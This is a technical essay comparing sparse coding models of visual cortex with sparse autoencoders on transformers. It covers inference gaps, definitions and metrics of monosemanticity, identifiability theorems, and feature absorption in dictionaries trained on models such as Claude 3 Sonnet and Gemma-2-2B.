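Let x be the list of activations that the transformer produces for one piece of text. The sparse autoencoder of Bricken and colleagues computes its own activations f and a reconstruction x̂ as follows:

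f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned baseline b from the activations, multiplies the result by a matrix of weights E, and adds a bias c for each latent. ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero, which is how most latents come to be exactly off. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the atoms dᵢ, each of length 1, in proportion to the latents' activations. Training adjusts all of these quantities together to lower

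L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

averaged over the data. Apart from a factor of ½, this is the energy function from the model of V1 with the cost |a|. What has changed is the inference. In the V1 model, the activations are whatever minimises the energy for one input. In the autoencoder, they are whatever the encoder's formula outputs, and the formula is only as good as its training has made it.

Bricken and colleagues used 512 to 131,072 latents for their 512 neurons, or one to 256 per neuron. The dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 latents, so its encoder and decoder each contained about 2.1 million weights. Some latents stopped activating during training, so the researchers periodically reset them to match samples that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. They used 8 billion samples because more training data seemed to make the latents sharper and easier to interpret.

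Cunningham and colleagues studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and used the atoms as the encoder's weights. Each latent's input therefore measures how well its atom matches the data. The drive bᵢ in the V1 circuit does the same, but there the units then compete. In the early layers, the latents scored well above neurons, and above the directions found by older statistical methods, on an automated test of interpretability. This advantage shrank with depth and almost disappeared in the final layer.

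In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Until then, it was unclear whether the method would work on a large commercial model. The team trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from the middle of the model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word). One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. But 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens.

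These autoencoders all used the L1 penalty, the sum of the activations in the loss above. It switches off weak latents but also shrinks strong ones, as in the earlier example, where an atom with a true value of 1 settled at 0.9. TopK autoencoders reuse Makhzani and Frey's rule of keeping only the k largest activations. This sets the sparseness directly, without a penalty that shrinks the activations. JumpReLU autoencoders give each latent a threshold, output zero below it and leave the value unchanged above it.

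Claude 3 Sonnet is now several generations old, and in their 2026 survey Barez and colleagues treat sparse autoencoders as one family of methods among several. They also describe them as a direct product of decades of work on sparse coding, which is true of the equations, although what the equations refer to has changed.

### Neurons as causes and neurons as data

Templeton and colleagues note in a footnote that researchers first used sparse dictionary learning to model neurons as the sparse factors behind natural images. In their own work, neurons are instead the data, and features are the sparse factors.

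In the V1 model, the data are pixels, and a neuron's activation measures how much of its atom is present. A sparse autoencoder's data are the activations of a transformer's neurons. It treats a layer of 512 neurons like an image with 512 pixels and learns patterns that recur across many such images. Its latents correspond to the V1 model's neurons, but they belong to a separate network that the transformer doesn't use.

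| | Sparse coding model of V1 | Sparse autoencoder on a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Pixels of an image patch | Activations of a trained network |
| What a neuron is | A sparse cause, with its own atom | One coordinate of the data |
| What the sparse causes are | The neurons themselves | Latents in a second network |
| Who uses the code | Later areas of the cortex, in theory | The researcher |
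| Inference | Repeated competition between units | One pass through an encoder |
| Loss | Squared error plus a cost of activity | The same |
| Effect of an error in the code | Later areas receive the wrong information | The description is wrong and the transformer runs as before |

The two uses also make opposite assumptions about neurons. Olshausen and Field assumed that neurons are sparse and that each one represents a piece of the picture. Researchers who fit sparse autoencoders expect each neuron to be a mixture that means little alone, and they look for the sparse causes behind the mixtures. Both assumptions can be correct because they concern different networks. The success of sparse autoencoders is therefore only indirect evidence for built-in sparseness. It suggests that a transformer's activations have a sparse description that people can partly read, but it doesn't show that training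 the neurons to be sparse would make them match that description.

The word "cause" has also changed its meaning. The causes of a photograph are objects and light, which exist whether or not a network models them, but nobody has an independent list of the causes of a transformer's activations. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth to optimise for, and that low error and sparseness are only proxies for interpretability. Without a ground truth, some later findings are hard to dismiss. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that the usual quality measures were broadly similar for trained transformers and random ones.

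### One pass or many

Using a trained formula instead of running a new search for each input is called amortised inference, because the work of training the formula is spread over all later inputs. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the best code available with the same dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for each activation.

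Three atoms in a plane are enough to show why a simple encoder falls short. Let each have length 1 and point 120 degrees from the others, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. Suppose activations are never negative and at most two atoms are present at once. Every point in the plane then has exactly one correct code, because it lies between two neighbouring atoms.

An encoder can use the atoms as its weights and have biases of zero. If the input is the first atom alone, the latents receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which gives the correct code, (1, 0, 0). If the input is the sum of the first two atoms, each of their latents receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). Doubling the encoder's weights would correct this case but would give 2 instead of 1 for a single atom.

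No other choice of weights helps. To be right in both cases, the first latent must get the same total input whether or not the second atom is present, so its weights must not respond to the second atom. The same is true of the third atom. But in a plane, only zero weights respond to neither of two atoms in different directions, and a latent with zero weights cannot detect anything. Adding a bias doesn't change this.

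Repeated inference solves the problem by adjusting each latent in response to the others. With a negligible penalty, each step in the competitive circuit sets each of the first two latents to 0.5 plus half the other's previous value. If both start at zero, they go through 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 towards 1, while the third stays at zero.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove the general case. When N features share a smaller number of dimensions, M, and at least two features can be active together, an encoder with one layer of weights followed by ReLU must get some codes wrong, even under conditions in which the correct codes can be recovered in principle. Their proof extends the argument above. Correct outputs for every single feature and every pair would require the latents not to interfere with one another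 at all, which takes N independent dimensions, and the data have only M.

The theorem shows that in the worst case some codes must come out wrong, but not that typical ones do. Earlier results that O'Neill and colleagues cite show that a well-trained encoder can identify the active features with high probability when the codes are random. The theorem also applies only to a single pass, so an encoder with several layers, or one that refines its answer repeatedly, can avoid this limit.

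To measure the gap in practice, O'Neill and colleagues made artificial data from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. When each method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, iterative sparse coding matched the true codes more than 10% better than the sparse autoencoder did. When they supplied the true dictionary, starting with the autoencoder's output and improving it step by step for each input gave the most accurate codes. An encoder with an extra layer also did better than the standard one when they trained both on the true codes, and by slightly more with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

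They also tested three kinds of inference on a real language model, learning dictionaries of 16,896 atoms for one layer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. For each method, a language model wrote explanations of 500 latents, and a second copy used each explanation to predict when the latent was active. The median score for these predictions was about 0.6 for both the standard autoencoder and the locally competitive algorithm, the iterative method closest to a cortical circuit. It was 0.83 for the autoencoder with an extra layer in its encoder. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the competitive algorithm's result to poor tuning and cannot yet explain why the extra layer helped. So far, more thorough inference has produced better codes on artificial data but not more readable latents in a transformer.

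Bricken and colleagues had chosen the weaker encoder partly on purpose. They tried several iterative methods but worried that these might be "too strong" and find features in the activations that the transformer itself cannot extract. A sparse autoencoder resembles one of the transformer's own layers, so it should be able to extract similar features. O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because the activations result from many rounds of computation. The disagreement exists only because one network produces the activations and a different one reads them.

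### When the dictionary belongs to the network

Training a network to be sparse from the start restores the arrangement of the V1 model, in which the units are the causes. This changes the consequences of reconstruction error. The dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues accounted for at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations. The transformer still used the remaining variance, up to 35%, which nobody reading the latents could see. If a layer of a cortex-like model passes on only its sparse code, later layers lose whatever the code leaves out, just as the reader does. A connection that bypasses the layer would let later layers use information missing from the code, so the guarantee that they use nothing hidden from the reader depends on the wiring as well as the training objective.

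A built-in dictionary also makes experiments on the network more direct. To find out what a latent does, Cunningham and colleagues changed its activation, used its atom to convert that change into a change in the transformer's own activations, and ran the remaining layers. With a built-in dictionary, the conversion is unnecessary because the next layer receives the latent's activation directly.

The amortisation gap remains, but it no longer separates the network from its description. In the example with three atoms, a network with the simple encoder would send 0.5 and 0.5 to its next layer, and a reader would see the same two numbers. These numbers would understate what is in the input, so the gap could still harm performance or make a unit harder to interpret. The worry about inference that is too strong disappears, because any feature that the inference recovers is one that the network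 has.

But a built-in dictionary has to fit inside the model, whereas researchers can make an added one as large as their budget allows without affecting the transformer. Templeton and colleagues thought that even 34 million latents were probably orders of magnitude too few to capture every feature, and that finding them all would take much more computing power than training the model had. A built-in dictionary also has to serve the model's main objective, and Bricken and colleagues concluded that predicting text favours units with several meanings even when activity is sparse. If a built-in unit turns out to have several meanings, researchers cannot blame the ambiguity on a poor autoencoder, because the network itself computes with that unit.

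## What it means for a unit to have one meaning

The argument's first premise is that "one meaning" is well defined and that a person can read it. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, calls a version of this premise the monosemanticity assumption. Under this assumption, every variable that a model represents has a single meaning in a good description of the model, and people can interpret each variable on its own. The essay adds that the assumption is hard to state precisely.

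### Five criteria

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) separates five criteria that researchers use when they call a unit monosemantic:

- Coherent inputs: the inputs that activate the unit belong together.
- Reliable detection: the unit's activity shows whether a particular concept is present.
- Short description: a few words are enough to explain when the unit is active.
- Single causal role: the unit does one job in the model's computation.
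- No further split: nobody can break the unit down into smaller components.

A unit can meet some of these criteria and fail others. Suppose a unit in an image classifier fires for every dog's snout and nothing else, but later layers don't use its output. It meets the criteria for inputs, detection and description, but it has no causal role.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* defines monosemanticity by two requirements. The unit must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting the unit further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. It treats the other criteria as either inconclusive evidence or descriptions of what makes a unit easy for people to understand. Barez and colleagues also require a causal test, calling a neuron polysemantic only if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing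 its activation affects the behaviour associated with both.

One objection is that whether a unit has one meaning depends on the "chosen level of detail". A unit for Albert Einstein has one meaning in a list of people, but one could also split that meaning into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) warns that unexamined assumptions about the right level of analysis may guide work that looks purely empirical. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, also define monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail. A researcher who picks the level after looking at the units can make almost any of them count as having one meaning by using a broad enough label.

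The causal requirement also assumes that the computation has one correct list of variables. An example in Chan's *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* (2024) casts doubt on this. A small network can multiply two numbers, x and y, by approximating (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracting the second from the first. Its units therefore respond to x + y or to x − y. A unit that responds to x + y is polysemantic if the variables are x and y, because it responds to both, but monosemantic if their sum counts as a variable. Changing the unit's activation doesn't show which description is correct, because both predict the same effect.

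Even if both objections have answers, the two requirements cover only half of the premise, because a unit can track one causal variable that nobody can put into words. If people are supposed to read the model, each unit also needs a short description, even if that isn't part of what monosemanticity means.

### Hard cases

Four kinds of neuron and one imaginary unit show where the criteria come apart.

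| Unit | Coherent inputs | Reliable detection | Short description | One causal variable | No useful split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cell | As shapes, not as objects | Contrast interferes | Yes | Yes, in the sparse coding model | Yes, in the sparse coding model |
| Complex cell | As shapes, not as objects | Contrast interferes | Yes | If later areas ignore exact position | If later areas ignore exact position |
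| Place cell | Within one room | Within one room | For one room | Part of one | No natural stopping point |
| Concept cell | Among the pictures tested | Among the pictures tested | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Entropy unit (imaginary) | To an expert | Yes | To an expert | Yes | Yes |

The pictures that activate a simple cell in V1 might show a tree trunk, a door frame and a lamp post, but each has the same edge in the same place. The cell's response also depends on contrast. If the response is a plain weighted sum, a full-contrast edge that half matches the cell's pattern has the same effect as a half-contrast edge that matches it fully. Competition between units reduces this ambiguity, because a unit that better matches the first edge can suppress the cell's response to it.

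A complex cell, also found in V1, responds to an edge at one angle anywhere within a small area. In David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's classic account, it pools the outputs of several simple cells, so it can be split into parts. But listing the positions separately adds nothing to the explanation if later areas respond the same way wherever the edge is. Later processing also distinguishes the complex cell from the neurons in vision models that, as Chan mentions, fire for unrelated things such as poetry and dice. Both kinds of unit respond to any of several inputs, but a network that has to distinguish poetry from dice must treat the two differently somewhere, using other units.

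Place cells, in the hippocampus, fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. They represent position, which is continuous, so there is no correct number of pieces to divide it into. Ten cells that each respond along 20 centimetres can cover a two-metre track, and so can twenty cells that each respond along 10. Each cell has one meaning in that setting, although locating the animal requires reading many of them. But when the animal enters a different room, many place cells fire in an unrelated spot or fall silent, which neuroscientists call remapping. A readable unit needs a label that holds across the inputs it receives, and a label such as "the north-east corner" is wrong for these cells in the new room.

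Concept cells are probably the closest thing in the brain to units with one meaning. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Her face and her written name share no visual pattern, so the obvious link between them is Berry herself.

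Researchers only have time to show a patient about a hundred pictures in a recording session, though. Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a neuron in this region responds to roughly half a percent of the things a person can recognise. For someone who recognises 10,000 people and objects, that is about fifty. The "Halle Berry neuron" may therefore respond to dozens of things that nobody showed the patient, and the recordings cannot establish whether these are related to her. Artificial units labelled from a few examples have the same problem, but researchers can check those labels by running millions more inputs through the model.

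In a comment on Chan's post, an imaginary unit tracks the entropy of a physical system, and the researcher studying it knows little thermodynamics. The researcher notices that the unit becomes more active when the system is warmer, but also when two separate gases mix, and concludes that it must be polysemantic. The unit has one meaning, but the researcher lacks the concept of entropy. Whether an observer thinks a unit represents several unrelated things can therefore depend as much on what the observer knows as on the unit.

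### Polysemanticity and superposition

Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one explanation for it. Chan accepts that superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity seen in practice, but also describes other causes.

The multiplying network has only two numbers to represent and enough units to do so, yet its units look polysemantic to anyone who thinks in terms of x and y. More generally, a network may place its features along directions that don't line up with single units, even if it has units to spare. It may also represent features nonlinearly, or memorise its data through combinations of units that have no meaning individually.

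Each cause needs a different remedy. Extra units can relieve superposition but do not align features with individual units, whereas a sparseness penalty encourages that alignment. However, the penalty may have side effects. Chan cites a January 2024 finding by Anthropic that forcing a one-layer transformer's activations to be sparse can lead it to use nonlinear representations. A unit in such a network could appear to have one meaning while some of the information moves into a form that can't be seen by examining single units.

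### How researchers measure it

When the true features are known, it is easy to measure whether a unit has one meaning. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) uses small networks whose features the experimenters chose. They present each feature alone and divide a unit's largest response by the sum of its responses to all the features. A unit that responds at 0.9 to one feature, 0.1 to another and 0 to the rest scores 0.9, which is below the 0.999 cut-off for calling a unit monosemantic. Researchers use indirect measures for brains and language models, because their true features are unknown.

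The most common test is automated interpretability, which O'Neill and colleagues used. It scores a language model's explanation of a unit by how well the explanation predicts the unit's activity. Chan reports that GPT-4's short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in a GPT-2 model captured more than half of the variance in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

A good score shows that an explanation predicts a unit's activity, but not that the unit has one meaning. Zhang and Wang imagine a unit that fires for both Socrates and Los Angeles, on about one in 10,000 tokens. A random test sample will probably contain neither, so the explanation "Socrates" looks perfect. Balancing the test so that half the examples activate the unit helps only partly. If 25 of 100 examples are about Socrates and 25 are about Los Angeles, the explanation "Socrates" still gets 75 right. The explanation "Socrates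 or Los Angeles" gets all 100 right, even though the unit has two meanings.

To make the test harder, Zhang and Wang had a language model rank three examples by how strongly they would activate a unit. Random guessing gets the order right one time in six. They tested more than 28,000 latents from over 600 sparse autoencoders. The quarter of latents that contributed most to total activity scored 61.8% on average, against 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, but the lower-scoring latents are the ones that matter most to anyone interpreting the model. Sparser dictionaries also tended to concentrate activity in fewer dominant latents, so more sparseness doesn't necessarily divide concepts more finely.

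Another approach measures how similar a unit's activating inputs are. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate image model to turn each picture into a vector, then compares the vectors. Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* that the resulting score depends heavily on the image model. The average similarity between pictures was 0.52 with CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3, and CLIP gave consistently higher monosemanticity scores.

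Filus and Pokuciński propose checking whether the inputs that activate a unit also activate the same other units. This check needs no external model, but it favours units tied to one kind of scene. A bird-wing unit scores well because wings usually appear with beaks and feathers. A V1-like edge unit might score badly because the same edge occurs in every kind of picture.

Researchers can also use labelled data to count how many units different concepts share. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) identified the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. About 38% of these units were common to all four in the model itself, compared with about 18% in a sparse autoencoder with 16,000 latents. They also scored how well a unit's activation levels separate concepts, from 0 to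 1. On a dataset with 14 topics, the average score was 0.405 for the model's own units, 0.621 for the autoencoder with 16,000 latents and 0.680 for one with 65,000.

These are large improvements, but the labels determine what counts as sharing. A unit for medical text would respond to both medical nouns and medical verbs, and this measure would penalize it for that. A unit also gets the maximum separation score if all its activity falls under one label, which can happen by chance when the unit rarely fires.

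### Readable scores from random networks

If these measures detect what a network has learned, they should give poor results for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, the new title of the random transformer study mentioned earlier. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained sparse autoencoders on both versions, sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder, and had a language model write and test explanations of those latents.

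The scores for trained and random transformers overlapped in many settings, especially in the largest model. In the smallest models, the trained versions still scored higher, which agrees with an earlier comparison by Bricken and colleagues on one-layer transformers. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word or word piece a new random vector every time it appeared.

Latents from a random transformer may score as interpretable because the network still gives each word a consistent starting vector, and its layers may preserve much of the sparse structure already present in text. An autoencoder can then find a latent that fires for one particular word, which is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features,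 while in random models the latents stayed tied to one or a few words. The interpretability score didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues don't claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained transformers.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained transformer and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. When they kept each atom within 37 degrees of its random starting direction, a fairly loose limit, the latents' average interpretability score was 0.88, against 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. In a stricter version, they froze the encoder's weights at random values. Only about 30% of latents then scored above 0.7, which is a clear drop, but those latents still looked readable despite their random input weights.

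Any claim that a sparse model is readable by construction therefore needs the same test run on an untrained copy with the same sparseness. Without that comparison, good explanations for 80% of the model's units are weak evidence. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a monosemanticity score to the training objective. This may produce better units, but a score the model was trained on is no longer independent evidence.

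Tests that change one thing at a time are more reliable. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly. They then checked whether the latents matched to that attribute switched on or off with it. The score on this test was near zero for untrained autoencoders and random activations, whereas the image-similarity score barely distinguished these from trained autoencoders.

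Such pairs show what a unit detects, but not what the model uses it for. To support a causal claim, researchers also need to change the unit's activation and check that the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts. Both experiments are practical in a cortex-like model of vision, where researchers can edit the input and set the units directly. They would still have to choose the level of detail before looking at the results.

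## When a sparse objective recovers the causes of its data

The second premise is that a sparse objective recovers the real causes of the data. Mathematicians treat this as a question of identifiability. A dictionary is identifiable if everyone who fits the data perfectly under the objective ends up with the same atoms. The atoms' order and length may differ, since doubling an atom's length and halving its activations gives the same fit, but neither difference affects what a unit stands for.

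In the sparse coding model, the data are the product of a dictionary and a table of activations. Countless pairs give the same product, just as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6, so the data alone don't reveal which pair produced them. The hope is that only one of those pairs has sparse activations.

### Conditions for a single answer

A simple case shows why sparseness helps. If each data point contains just one atom, at varying strength, all the points made from that atom lie on one line through the origin, so each line visible in the data gives an atom. If each point contains two atoms, the points lie on planes instead, and the planes that share an atom cross along its line.

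In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved a general version for data points that combine at most k of m atoms. No two different codes with k or fewer active units may produce the same data point. This condition fails if k is 2 and one atom is the sum of two others, because the same point could then come from either the one atom or the pair. The data must also cover enough combinations. If every group of k atoms contributes k + 1 points with random activations, the dictionary is unique with probability one. With ten atoms and three active at a time, there are 120 groups, so 480 points are enough. With 1,000 atoms and ten active, the same rule gives more than 10²⁴ points. Nobody could collect that many, but the theorem doesn't show that all of them are necessary.

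*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends the result to noisy data and weakens its conditions. The data need not contain every group of atoms, as long as each atom belongs to the same number of the groups that occur and the groups containing it have no other atom in common. For example, ten atoms arranged in a circle satisfy this if the data contain only the ten runs of three neighbours. The requirement that atoms differ is also mild. If k atoms are active at a time, almost every dictionary meets it when the data have at least 2k dimensions. Six numbers per data point can therefore be enough to identify ten atoms when three are active at a time.

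Hillar and Sommer used their theorem to explain a curious result with photographs. Researchers had replaced the pixels in each 16 × 16 patch with half as many random mixtures of those pixels, then trained a dictionary on the mixtures. The atoms looked like noise, but correlating each unit's activity with the original patches revealed the familiar edge patterns. The code had survived even though the atoms were unreadable, so anyone interpreting a cortex-like model should look at when its units are active as well as at their weights.

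These theorems describe a perfect solution but don't give a method for finding one. They also limit the number of active units, whereas the L1 penalty adds up the activations.

### Independence as another route

Independent component analysis (ICA) reaches a unique answer by assuming instead that the causes vary independently of one another. It searches for the directions that make the recovered causes as independent as possible. Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that this determines the causes, up to order and scale, if there are at least as many measurements as causes and at most one cause has a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

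The shape of the data explains the exception. Two independent Gaussian causes of equal strength produce a round cloud of points, which looks the same from every direction. Two sparse causes produce a cross whose arms point along the atoms, because usually at most one cause is far from zero.

Classical ICA can't handle more causes than measurements. Hillar and Sommer's theorem can, and it requires varied combinations of causes rather than strict independence. Both approaches share the sparse coding model's assumption that causes add up. Objects in a scene don't combine this way, since adding the pixels of an elephant photograph to those of a ball photograph gives a double exposure. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that when causes combine nonlinearly, independence alone isn't enough to determine a unique answer.

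Klindt and colleagues suggest that a trained network may already have undone the nonlinearity. In their example, the sum of an image model's internal vectors for an elephant and a pink ball was close to its vector for a picture of both.

### A classifier with one unit per cause

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) turn this suggestion into theorems about networks that learn to classify. They assume that an unknown but reversible function turns hidden variables into an input, and the network predicts the input's label. If the network has at least as many units as the hidden variables have dimensions that affect the label, then in every optimal network the activity that matters for the label is a weighted sum of the hidden variables. With fewer units, the best representation is generally nonlinear.

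A weighted sum still mixes variables, so Zhou and Klindt give two ways to separate them. The first applies sparse decoding to the network's activity as a second step. This can recover the hidden variables if they are sparse and the labels preserve enough information about them, which is what researchers hope a sparse autoencoder does. In the second, the units themselves separate the variables, so this result comes closest to supporting a built-in objective. It assumes that there are exactly as many units as hidden variables, that neither can be negative, and that the labels and variables are related in certain ways. If training then picks the network with the lowest mean squared activity among those that classify equally well, each unit encodes exactly one variable.

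Two independent variables that are never negative and have a mean and variance of 1 illustrate the reason. A unit that copies one of them has a mean squared activation of 1² + 1 = 2. A unit that outputs their sum divided by √2 also has a variance of 1, which the theorem holds fixed, but its mean is 1.41, so its mean squared activation is 2 + 1 = 3. Their difference divided by √2 would have a mean of 0 and a mean squared activation of only 1, but it is sometimes negative, and the units cannot output negative numbers. The permitted unit with the lowest mean squared activation is therefore one that copies a single variable.

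In simulations with ten random starts per setting, every type of network represented the hidden variables linearly. Only networks with nonnegative units and sparse, nonnegative data learned one variable per unit, and they took a long time to do so. Zhou and Klindt also tried the second step, running dictionary learning on a classifier's activity. The learned latents correlated at about 0.86 with the true variables when one variable was active at a time, and less when more were active.

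This supports the premise, but only under narrow conditions. The theorem requires labels, the best possible training result and exactly the right number of units, and its objective penalizes squared activity, not the L1 sum. Zhou and Klindt found that separation survived moderate violations of several assumptions but got much worse when the hidden variables could be negative. They consider the largest gap to be the assumption that the world has a true set of sparse causes. Klindt and colleagues had earlier called that assumption controversial and compared it to believing in an ideal Platonic reality.

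### Where training can get stuck

Even if the best dictionary is unique, training may not find it. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyses sparse autoencoders and related methods using a simplified loss that considers one feature at a time and has no L1 term. It shows that this loss has spurious minima, where changing the encoder or the decoder alone does not lower the loss even though a better dictionary exists.

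Tang and colleagues' smallest example has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two units. One unit responds to both features and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while the other is never active. The squared error is ½ for each feature, or 1 in total, compared with 0 for a perfect dictionary. The second unit could represent one of the features, but it receives no learning signal because it is never active. They prove that a solution like this exists for every way of dividing the features among shared units that an encoder can carry out.

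The proof doesn't show that training usually stops there. Real training changes the encoder and decoder together, and a sparseness penalty would alter the loss. Dead units can also be revived. Tang and colleagues reset inactive latents while training an autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, and reached a lower final loss. SAILnet's self-adjusting thresholds also guard against dead units.

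### Every dog is an animal

The uniqueness theorems require causes to appear in varied combinations, and many causes don't. If every cup in the training pictures stood on a saucer, a single cup-and-saucer atom would rebuild the pictures as well as two separate atoms, with a lower sparsity penalty, and nothing in the data could correct the mistake.

A hierarchy is the one-way version of this problem. Every dog is an animal, but some animals, such as cats, are not dogs. Let "animal" be the direction (1, 0) and "dog" the direction (0, 1). A cat is (1, 0), and a dog is (1, 1) because it has both properties. One dictionary has an atom for each property. Another keeps the animal atom but replaces the dog atom with a merged one, (0.71, 0.71), which also has length 1.

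| Input | Activations with separate atoms | L1 cost | Activations with animal and merged atoms | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Dog (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries have two atoms and reconstruct both inputs exactly, so they differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the dictionary with the merged atom. Counting active units instead of taking the L1 sum gives the same ranking, as do the other two penalties that Olshausen and Field tried. In the merged dictionary, the dog unit has absorbed "animal", and the animal unit is inactive whenever the animal is a dog.

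The competitive circuit from the model of V1 would produce this silence automatically. With λ at 0.1, the merged unit settles at 1.31 when the input is a dog. The match between the two atoms is 0.71, so the animal unit receives a drive of 1 and inhibition of 0.71 × 1.31 = 0.93, which leaves 0.07, below its threshold.

If the dog property sometimes occurred without the animal property, the merged dictionary would fail, because no nonnegative combination of its atoms gives (0, 1). Garfinkle and Hillar's condition rules out hierarchies for the same reason. Every group of causes that includes "dog" also includes "animal", so no set of these groups has only "dog" in common.

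### Too many units, or no right number

Independent causes can also merge if there are spare units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six units can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine units can do it with only one active, by giving each combination, such as "blue square", its own unit. If the colour and shape directions are orthogonal, the sparsity penalty falls from 2 to 1.41, as it did for the dog.

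Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem allows for a dictionary that is too large, but each surplus unit removes at least one atom from the guarantee. With six true atoms, the guarantee covers at most three when there are nine units and none when there are twelve. A dictionary that is too small must leave out some causes or combine them, and nobody knows the right size for natural data. The theorem also requires the strengths of colour and shape to vary separately, because a single blue-square atom fits the data perfectly if they always rise and fall together.

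For a continuous cause, there may be no right number of atoms. Leask and colleagues cite a finding by Joshua Engels and colleagues that a cluster of latents for GPT-2 represents the days of the week as a cycle. Suppose a network places a variable on a circle of radius 1, and the atoms are unit vectors spaced evenly around it. If the atoms are 60 degrees apart, a point halfway between two of them has an L1 penalty of 1.155. Halving the spacing lowers this to 1.035, and halving it again lowers it to 1.009. Adding atoms always reduces this penalty slightly, and rotating the whole set leaves it unchanged.

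The edges in Olshausen and Field's dictionary are of this kind, because their position, angle and scale vary continuously. Garfinkle and Hillar note that many algorithms and image collections lead to similar edge patterns, so the family of atoms is stable even if individual atoms are not. That instability does little harm to readability, since an edge at 42 degrees is as easy to describe as one at 45.

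### What happens in sparse autoencoders

Nearly all the large-scale evidence comes from dictionaries that researchers added to models after training. This evidence is relevant to whether a sparse objective recovers the causes of its data because the dictionaries use almost the same loss as sparse coding, although some of their failures may come from their one-pass encoder.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect in the dog example and first produced it in a small test. They made data from four orthogonal features and trained an autoencoder with four latents on it. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature. When the second feature could occur only with the first, the first latent stopped responding whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's atom became a mixture of both features. The other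 two latents still matched their features.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One latent detected words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but did not activate on "short". A latent specific to the word "short" activated instead, and its atom contained a small component in the "starts with S" direction. They then switched off one latent at a time while the model named the first letter. Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. That effect disappeared if they removed the S component from its atom beforehand, so the model had been using that component to name the letter.

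Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparseness didn't solve it. They distinguish it from feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one. For example, one autoencoder had separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a lower-case l. Splitting is fairly harmless because the parts have clear labels and together cover the concept. Absorption is harder to notice because the label "starts with S" looks right until someone tests an exception. Chanin and colleagues say this matters most when people rely on a latent to catch every case of something, such as deceptive behaviour.

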